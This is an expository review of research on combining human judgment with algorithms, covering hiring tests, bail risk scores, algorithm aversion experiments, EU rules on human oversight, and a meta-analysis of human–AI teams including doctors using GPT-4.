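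Firms learn how long applicants would stay only by hiring them. The green applicants whom a manager passed over might have left even sooner than the people hired instead, in which case the manager was right to make an exception. Hoffman and colleagues could partly check this because managers hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than that yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than that red, and yellows stayed 12% longer. These later hires may not resemble the applicants who were never hired, but their results provide no evidence that managers had spotted hidden talent.

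The data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow after every green had declined would appear to have made an exception. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers might also have been looking for productive workers instead of loyal ones. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

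No firm let the test decide alone, and none assigned discretion to managers at random. The study therefore shows that managers who frequently overrode the test did worse than those who occasionally did, but it doesn't show that never overriding it would be best. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's impressions could be worth more where the work is complex or depends on a team.

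### Judges who overrode a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. The study covered bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. From October 2016 to March 2020, judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation. In 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

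A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one without being any better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

This has the same difficulty as the hiring study, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done. The court's rota partly solved the problem by assigning defendants to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of the misconduct rate if judges released everyone below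 that score. The researchers repeated this at many scores to estimate the algorithm's results across the whole range of release rates.

Judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though the 69% figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everybody. These estimates depend on extrapolating correctly, but with a more cautious method, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

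The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain it. The correlation between judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and did so for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. This complicates the claim that people make too many exceptions, since the judges differed in which exceptions they made.

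In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm considered, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release was charged with serious violence.

A city would struggle to identify its best judges, so letting only them overrule the algorithm would be difficult in practice. Most estimates of individual judges' skill are too imprecise, and only one of the characteristics the researchers examined made a clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but years of experience, legal training and political affiliation did not predict skill.

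The judges also had little chance of learning an unusual fact that the algorithm didn't account for and that should change its prediction. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything there. Allegheny County's hotline workers had much more information when they caught some of their tool's errors.

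### Goals the score omits, and changed conditions

A judge who seems inaccurate may have a goal that the score does not measure. Some may accept more missed court dates to prevent violence, but when Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Others may care about racial fairness. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. These judges tended to be the more accurate ones, so a concern for fairness does not explain the poor results of the rest.

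These checks work because the law gives bail judges a single, measurable goal. Judges passing sentence and colleges choosing students may consider several goals. If a college wants both high grades and a varied class, evidence that a formula predicts grades better than the admissions staff is not enough to show that it chooses better students. To compare their choices, somebody first has to decide how much each goal counts.

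Officials also respond to pressures that have little to do with accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual rate. Misconduct hardly changed, so following recommendations to detain more often for a few weeks did not bring the gain calculated in the 2023 study for following the algorithm throughout.

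A model can also become less accurate when conditions change. The city stopped using its bail algorithm in early 2020, when the pandemic halted in-person interviews, and the study's data end then too. The study therefore measured the loss of 2.4 points during a stable period and with a tool that the city had updated several times.

A supporter of this view can answer that the city should monitor the algorithm and withdraw it if its accuracy falls, without letting every judge overrule it in every case. This is a good answer when outcomes are known quickly, but a bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default. In the meantime, an officer who hears that the town's main employer is closing knows something the monitoring will miss.

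### What the view does not claim

The more accurate party may still be a poor predictor. In a Pennsylvania study that Dawes and colleagues describe, parole interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with how prisoners did after release. A formula using three facts had a correlation of 0.22, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

Under this view, people can still gather the facts. Dana and Thomas (2006) argue in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* that clinicians supply information that formulas would otherwise lack, and that a mechanical rule should then combine it. For example, Einhorn's formula for Hodgkin's disease was useless without pathologists to rate the slides.

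Letting the more accurate party decide alone gives up any chance of doing better than that party. With the model in charge, the bank stays at 85 correct decisions, while choosing perfectly between the two parties would give 93. For this reason, In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* rejects removing people, although it agrees that they often make a good system's decisions worse. Pursuing those 8 extra correct decisions costs money, however. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports operations researcher Gérard Cachon's argument that the more accurate an AI system becomes, the less often careful checking finds an error, and the more a firm must pay to keep its staff checking.

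The same reasoning favours the person wherever the person is more accurate. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which a specialist in an intensive care unit, who had examined the patients, made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A hospital that followed this view would have left those predictions to the specialist. It would have had to reconsider a few years later, when a new version, APACHE-III, proved better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

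## The view that people accept an algorithm more readily when a person has a say

An accurate algorithm improves decisions only when people use it, and many professionals never do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions, more than fifty years after Meehl's review.

On this view, letting a person change an algorithm's answer can be worthwhile even if the changes make the answer slightly worse, because more people will then use the algorithm. That person can also take responsibility for the decision, which matters to the people it affects and matters legally in Europe. Neither argument depends on synergy, but the first holds only if people use an adjustable algorithm considerably more than a fixed one and their changes don't cancel out the gain from greater use.

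### When people turn an algorithm down

Whether people avoid an algorithm depends on what they have seen it do and what else they could choose. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In three, the task was to forecast business students' success, and in the other two, it was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the algorithm's for the students and 90 to 97% larger for the states.

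In four of the experiments, the researchers varied what participants saw before choosing whether the model's or a person's forecasts would determine their pay. Some saw the model's past forecasts next to the right answers, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither. In all four, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Most of those who saw both had seen the model beat the person, and even they chose the model less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, although in one experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

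The confidence ratings suggest why. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and about 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was also about 2.6, whether or not they had seen their own mistakes. Seeing the model's errors therefore left participants about as confident in the model as in their own forecasts, and most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

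Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference among people who had not seen an algorithm make mistakes. Besides the weight-guessing experiment, they asked 215 people to predict how songs would rank in the next music chart. Participants gave the same advice a weight of 37% when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 21% when it was labelled as coming from other people. The weights were 38% and 26% when 286 participants predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict this last result, who on average expected participants to favour the human advice.

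People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task and had them choose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when it was their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgment.

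Professionals may be harder to persuade than these participants. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. These professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When given algorithmic advice, they made less accurate forecasts than ordinary participants, who used it more.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also mostly chose the model, or were evenly split, when they had not seen it perform. Which result applies to a workplace depends on how quickly people learn about errors. A sales planner sees the software's errors every month and may soon lose confidence in it, while a loan officer does not get feedback that quickly.

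### Letting people change the forecast

The experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested whether people would use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect if they could change its forecasts. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a mathematics test. They had nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject, and a statistical model used the same facts. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

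Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Most had to choose in advance between using only their own forecasts and using the model's. The researchers varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits on those changes. The table shows how many people chose the model.

| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Laboratory | Online |
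|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace up to 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share who used it by 21 percentage points, and raising the limit to 10 percentiles made no clear further difference. People with the 10-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only about 5 percentiles on average, and those with the 2-percentile limit moved them by 1.3. In both experiments, the groups that could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors than the group that could not, because more of their members used the model.

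These participants made their choice before using the model or learning how well they had done. Since people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, the researchers ran a third experiment, with 818 people, in two rounds. In the first round, they randomly assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or to adjust them freely. Being able to adjust the forecasts raised satisfaction about as much with the 10-percentile limit as without it.

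After learning how large their errors had been, participants chose how to make ten more forecasts. More than 80% in every group used the model in some way. Among those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged. Having a say may therefore make people more willing to give it up later. However, those forced to use the model unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how inaccurate theirs might be.

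In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted the model within the limit, 18.2 for those who used it unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Participants had chosen their own method, so these figures partly reflect who chose each method. The first round allows a fairer comparison because participants were assigned at random. In that round, too, free adjustment was less accurate than the unchanged model, while limited adjustment was about as accurate.

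An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* suggests why people like having a say. People tend to think that algorithms weigh facts more consistently than humans do, but that humans are better at learning from mistakes and noticing exceptions. They may therefore want to be able to step in when they see an exception like Meehl's broken leg. But people who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles were nearly as happy as those with a much looser limit, even though such a small change would do almost nothing about a broken leg. They seem to care more about having some control than about having enough to correct a serious error.

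People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, permission to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. This suggests that people dislike committing themselves to anybody else's forecast, whether a human or a machine made it.

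None of these participants were professional forecasters. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Massey described working with schools that ranked applicants with an advisory model. Staff were sceptical at first but came to follow the model almost completely, although they could change whatever they liked. This matches the third experiment, but it is a consultant's recollection, with no figures and no comparison group.

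### An adjustable algorithm that lost accuracy

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same mathematics-test task to measure both uptake and accuracy. Their 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's. The researchers selected estimates that differed by no more than 2 percentiles and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Participants therefore had no reason to prefer the algorithm for its accuracy.

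For the 108 people in the delegation group, the chosen source's estimate became their answer. The other 184 could change the estimate as much as they wanted before submitting it. Everyone predicted the results of 20 students and chose a source once for every five. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy but received no feedback during the experiment.

| Result | Full delegation | Free adjustment |
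|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the submitted predictions (0–100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

People who could adjust the estimates chose the algorithm more often and were more confident in their predictions, but their predictions were about 3% less accurate. All three differences were statistically significant.

The loss came from poorly targeted changes, not from people approving whatever they saw. They changed 63% of all estimates, but only 60% of those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones. Their changes to the worst estimates were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that these participants failed to act as an "emergency brake".

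Participants had only the facts the model had used, which probably explains much of this. If a student with a weak profile did very well in the test, the model's estimate would be far too low, but participants could not have known this from the profile. They were less likely to change very high or very low estimates. Sele and Chugunova accept that experts, or people with other information, might make better changes. When participants changed an estimate, they moved it less if it came from the algorithm than if it came from humans, even though the two sets of estimates were almost identical.

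This experiment supports the argument from uptake less strongly than the earlier ones do. Letting participants adjust the algorithm raised its uptake by 7 percentage points, compared with 21 to 44 in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Two thirds of choices already favoured the algorithm under full delegation, so uptake had less room to rise, and participants were not giving up their own forecasts to use it. The additional uptake also did not improve accuracy, since the human estimates were as accurate as the algorithm's.

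Participants nevertheless wanted people to stay involved. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and half answered above 85. They may not have realised that human changes can reduce accuracy, or they may have thought the loss was worth accepting.

### When higher uptake outweighs lower accuracy

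Suppose a company's sales forecasters have an average error of 20 units when they work unaided. The company's algorithm has an average error of 15, which rises to 17 when forecasters adjust its figures. If they cannot adjust the algorithm, 40% of them use it. If they can, 75% do. The others continue to work unaided. The company's average error is then:

Fixed algorithm: 0.40 × 15 + 0.60 × 20 = 18.00

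Adjustable algorithm: 0.75 × 17 + 0.25 × 20 = 17.75

The adjustable version is better for the company, although it is worse for every forecaster who would have used the fixed one. The margin is small. If uptake of the fixed version rose from 40% to 45%, the two would be equally good, and above 45% the fixed version would be better. The fixed version would also be better if uptake of the adjustable one fell below about 67%.

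Using the fixed algorithm reduces a forecaster's error by 5 units, and using the adjustable one reduces it by 3. The adjustable version therefore needs at least 5/3 as many users to reduce total error as much. If more than 60% of forecasters accept the fixed algorithm, the adjustable one reduces total error by less, even if everybody uses it.

The results in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* allow a rough version of the same calculation. Online uptake was 47% for the fixed model and 71% for the one people could adjust by up to 10 percentiles. Combined with the errors from the third experiment, these rates would give an average error of 21.5 percentiles for the fixed model and 19.8 for the adjustable one. If people could adjust the model freely and uptake stayed at 71%, the average error would again be 21.5, with no advantage over the fixed model. Limiting changes therefore matters as much as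 allowing them. In the Wharton interview, Simmons says he prefers small adjustments for the same reason, since they can only make the algorithm a little worse.

This reasoning assumes that people who refuse the algorithm forecast as well as everybody else. But the best forecasters may be the ones who refuse, because they have good reason to trust their own judgment. If so, their refusal reduces accuracy less than the calculation implies.

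It also assumes that the company cannot require everyone to use the algorithm. If it could, its average error would be 15, which neither version achieves when use is voluntary. Massey predicts that staff would revolt against such a requirement, but none of these experiments tested what employees do when they have no choice. Customers can usually go elsewhere, but people with a case before a court or benefits office cannot, so an argument for human involvement there has to rest mainly on something other than uptake.

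### Someone to answer for the decision

An applicant who is refused a bank loan may want to speak to someone who can explain the refusal, listen to new facts and change the decision. If the bank has made a mistake, the applicant may also want someone to answer for it. These are reasons to involve a person even if that person is no more accurate than the model. Sele and Chugunova list human agency, accountability and legal safeguards among the purposes of human oversight, alongside quality control.

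Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, reflects some of these concerns. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can ask for a human to review the decision. Article 22 applies to a bank whose model refuses loans without any human involvement, but not if a loan officer genuinely makes the final decision.

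Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and assessing people's credit.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date covers the sections of the Act that regulate high-risk systems, including Article 14. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

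A human role meant to satisfy the law needs a different design from one meant to encourage uptake. To encourage uptake with little loss of accuracy, a company should give people as little control as they will accept, such as letting them adjust a forecast by up to 2 percentiles. Someone with that much control cannot correct a forecast that is 40 percentiles wrong, let alone stop the system. An overseer who can reverse any output has the freedom that Article 14 requires, but free adjustment reduced accuracy in the mathematics-test experiments.

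### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that these policies rely on checks that people cannot perform. Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials may overrule an algorithm at their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

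Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an organisation can appoint somebody to approve whatever the algorithm recommends. They also don't cover many of the most disputed government algorithms, such as those in criminal courts, where an official already makes the final decision. Green argues that giving people real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because most research finds that they are bad at telling which recommendations to overrule. Sele and Chugunova's later results are consistent with that finding.

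Rules that require meaningful human involvement are meant to prevent rubber-stamping, but Green found that none of them defines "meaningful" precisely. The rules tend to require that officials can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. Officials in high-stakes settings can usually overrule it already. Explanations can make people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations are wrong, and neither training nor explicit instructions to check an automated system stop people from relying on it too much.

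An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts more accurately than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. This is difficult, and Green argues that judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green's second objection is that promising human oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use the scores with discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences. Green thinks a court that doesn't trust a tool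 without human correction should insist on a better tool or use none.

Oversight can also shift blame onto people with little power. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after a false match by facial-recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to put such a system into use.

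This is a serious problem for the argument from responsibility. If a bank holds a loan officer responsible for model errors that the officer can't realistically detect, customers get someone to blame but not a better decision or a better model.

### What supporters of human oversight can reply

Supporters can accept that untested oversight is unreliable and still hold that some people can oversee an algorithm reliably. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline workers overruled many of their tool's errors. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, these workers had information that the faulty scores did not reflect. Before a system goes into use, an experiment can test whether a particular official can catch its mistakes.

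Green's own proposal would require such experiments. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show that staff can perform the oversight the agency promises. The agency would test this oversight first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. It could adopt the algorithm only after a public review, and would have to monitor its staff's decisions afterwards. Green does not want to remove people from decisions in general, and would leave decisions that require a lot of individual judgment mainly or entirely to people.

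A right to human review can also bring in information that routine supervision misses. An officer who checks every refusal sees only what the model saw, but an applicant who appeals may bring a corrected payslip or proof that somebody else ran up the debt. Decisive information of this kind justifies overruling a model. Green objects on practical grounds that people have to request a review after the harm has occurred, and that many don't know they can or lack the means to do so. A bank could reduce this problem by telling every refused applicant how to appeal and by answering appeals quickly.

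The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, so having a human overseer does not excuse a bad model. How well this will work is unknown. The delay to December 2027 was partly to allow time for technical standards that will set out how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Given Green's criticism, those standards should be judged by whether they require evidence that overseers catch errors or only that somebody has the power to overrule the system.

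The person who makes the final decision does not have to be the one held responsible for it. A bank can be liable for its model's errors while a loan officer explains decisions and hears appeals. The people who chose the model would then have a reason to improve it, and applicants would still have somebody to talk to. Supporters of this arrangement can no longer claim that the officer makes decisions more accurate, but the argument from responsibility never depended on that.

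## How combined decisions score against the better of person and algorithm

The first view of combining predicts that a combination will usually beat the better of its two parts, and the second predicts that it will not. The average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports the second view, but results depend heavily on whether the person or the algorithm performs better alone. Most of the experiments were done before people commonly used language models, so later studies matter too.

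### How the 2024 meta-analysis worked

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report how well the person, the AI and the combination each performed, with enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers covered 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, because some experiments tested several versions of an AI or scored people in several ways.

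Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality ratings. To compare them, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g:

g = (combination's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

A small correction keeps g from overstating the difference in experiments with few participants. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the number of correct decisions on 100 loan applications had a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 would mean 5 more correct decisions on average.

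On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the person alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). In the loan example, that is about 2 fewer correct decisions than the better of the officer and the AI, and about 6 more than the officer alone.

The loss does not depend on any one study. Leaving out each effect size, experiment or paper in turn gave averages between −0.28 and −0.19. Tests found no sign of publication bias in the comparison with the better of person and algorithm. In the comparison with people alone, less precise studies reported larger gains, which may mean that journals favoured experiments in which AI helped. The average gain of 0.64 over people alone may therefore be too high.

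### How the comparison changes the answer

The same 370 effect sizes can support quite different claims, depending on the comparison. The AI performed better than the person in 249 of them, and the person performed better in the other 121. The table shows the average g for each comparison.

| Combination compared with | All results | AI stronger alone | Person stronger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
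| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

The third row is the same comparison as the second when the AI is stronger, and the same as the first when the person is stronger. The figures still differ slightly because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each row.

A software company can cite the first row as evidence that AI helps people. Someone who wants people to supervise AI can cite the second row, although the overall average of 0.30 in that row could be due to chance. A critic of combining human and AI decisions can cite the third.

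Combinations can beat both people and AI on average and still lose to the better of the two on each task. Suppose that on one task the AI alone gets 90% right, the person alone 60%, and the combination 80%. On another task, the person alone gets 90% right, the AI alone 60%, and the combination 85%. The combination averages 82.5% across the two tasks, while the person and the AI each average 75%. But on each task, the combination scores below the 90% that the better of the two gets alone.

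Vaccaro and colleagues first called a gain over the person alone "weak synergy", according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. A reviewer objected that synergy should benefit both parties, and that under the researchers' definition people would also have synergy with Google or Word. The researchers then changed the term to "augmentation".

A company that gives its staff an AI tool and compares their results before and after can detect augmentation, but not a loss against the AI alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. Malone calls the loss the team's most surprising finding, because many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

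### Fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that produced a loss on one task and a gain on the other. Participants came from the same pool and used the same interface for both tasks, and the AI was equally accurate on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
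| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's scores by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. On the reviews, however, the combination was still 4 points worse than the AI alone. On the birds, the person alone was better than the AI, so the 9-point gain put the combination ahead of both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

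Part of the difference comes from how accurate the person and the AI were on their own. If their errors were unrelated, only the AI would be right on about 33% of the reviews and only the person on about 15%. To beat the AI, participants would have to keep their own answer more than 2.2 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. With the bird photographs, only the person would be right on about 22% and only the AI on about 14%. To improve on their own score, participants would have to accept the AI's answer more than 1.6 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. The bird task therefore required somewhat less skill at choosing between the two answers. Someone who recognises a bird can also see that a label is wrong.

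The results also varied by type of task. The average g against the better party was −0.27 for 336 results from decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, and 0.19 for 34 results from creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit combinations because a person can supply the idea while the AI does the routine work of filling it out. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

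Decisions with a numerical answer had an average g of −0.81, one of the worst results, although there were only 24 of them. A simple average of two numerical estimates can be more accurate than either one, so people who see an algorithm's estimate evidently do not combine it with their own as well as a good formula could.

### Narrow tasks and missing feedback

The meta-analysis covers only a few of the ways in which people and AI can work together. In nearly all of the experiments, the AI gave advice and the person decided, and only three divided the task between them in advance. In 65 of the 370 results, researchers had simulated the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the range of set-ups was narrow and conclude that researchers should look for better ways to combine people and AI, not give up on combining them. The loss is therefore evidence against the advisor set-up, which most organisations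 still use.

A related criticism is that participants had little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers. In a typical experiment, people had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included groups that received this feedback.

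Compared with the better of person and algorithm, combined decisions had an average g of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers, with an average g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the outcome.

This evidence is tentative. The averages with feedback could be due to chance, and the 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The criticism also applies more to jobs with quick feedback, such as sales planning, than to lending, where staff are closer to the participants who got no feedback.

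### Wide variation around the average

The average loss is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform. About 98% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies, and the other 2% comes from chance in sampling participants. The underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. Among 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat the better of person and algorithm in 140, or 44%, though some of these gains were probably due to chance.

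The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. The average effect was −0.54 in the two thirds of results where the AI was stronger, and 0.46 where the person was stronger. If those averages stayed the same, the overall loss would disappear if the person were stronger in about 54% of results instead of 33%. A different selection of tasks could therefore have led to a finding of "no difference" without any change in how people use advice.

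This weakens the claim that combinations lose in general, but strengthens the claim that they lose when a more accurate algorithm advises a person. An organisation that knows its algorithm is more accurate than its staff should expect such a set-up to do worse than the algorithm alone, unless its own tests show otherwise. As models improve, this will apply to more organisations.

### Aims other than average accuracy

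Combining human and AI decisions might also have benefits that an average score doesn't measure. According to Nature Human Behaviour, a reviewer of the meta-analysis argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare, serious errors. The reviewer wrote that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this matters and added a recommendation to weight errors by how serious their consequences are.

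Weighting errors by their cost can reverse a comparison based on accuracy. Suppose the bank's model makes 15 errors in 100 decisions and the officer with the model's advice makes 20. Two of the model's errors are loans to fraudsters, which cost 50 times as much as an ordinary error, and the officer catches one of them. The model's errors then cost 13 + 100 = 113 units and the combination's cost 19 + 50 = 69, so the combination is much cheaper despite being less accurate.

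Researchers need to test separately whether people catch the serious errors. The Allegheny County hotline workers caught some, but participants in the mathematics-test experiment did not focus their changes on the worst estimates.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue more broadly against treating synergy as the main standard. They point out that synergy is a yes-or-no measure of relative accuracy. A team that scores 58% passes if the person scores 55% and the AI 56%, while a team that scores 94% fails if the AI alone scores 95%. Most people would prefer the second team. The overall score can also hide a loss for one group of patients or applicants, and it leaves out fairness, legal compliance and accountability.

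They also object that synergy can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI's advice about the next patient. Synergy also may not last after a software update or once staff change their habits.

Ferrario and colleagues' final objection is that a combination can achieve synergy by a tiny margin while requiring much more time, training or monitoring. They propose "efficient" complementarity, which considers both the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. They would treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a team's decisions are reliable, alongside others such as whether the team follows professional standards.

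These are good reasons to measure more than accuracy, but they do not all favour combinations. If a hospital counts the doctor's time, a combination that is no more accurate than the AI alone looks worse than it does on accuracy alone. A patient deciding whether to accept a team's diagnosis would still want to know if the AI by itself makes fewer mistakes.

### Doctors with language models

Some of the best evidence on whether results differ with language models comes from medicine, where several trials randomly assigned doctors to work with or without one. In the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. All could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones. Experts scored the doctors' reasoning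 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors gained little from using GPT-4, although it scored much higher than they did when it worked alone, with a median of 92%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the trial did not measure why this happened. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, points out that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was also exploratory.

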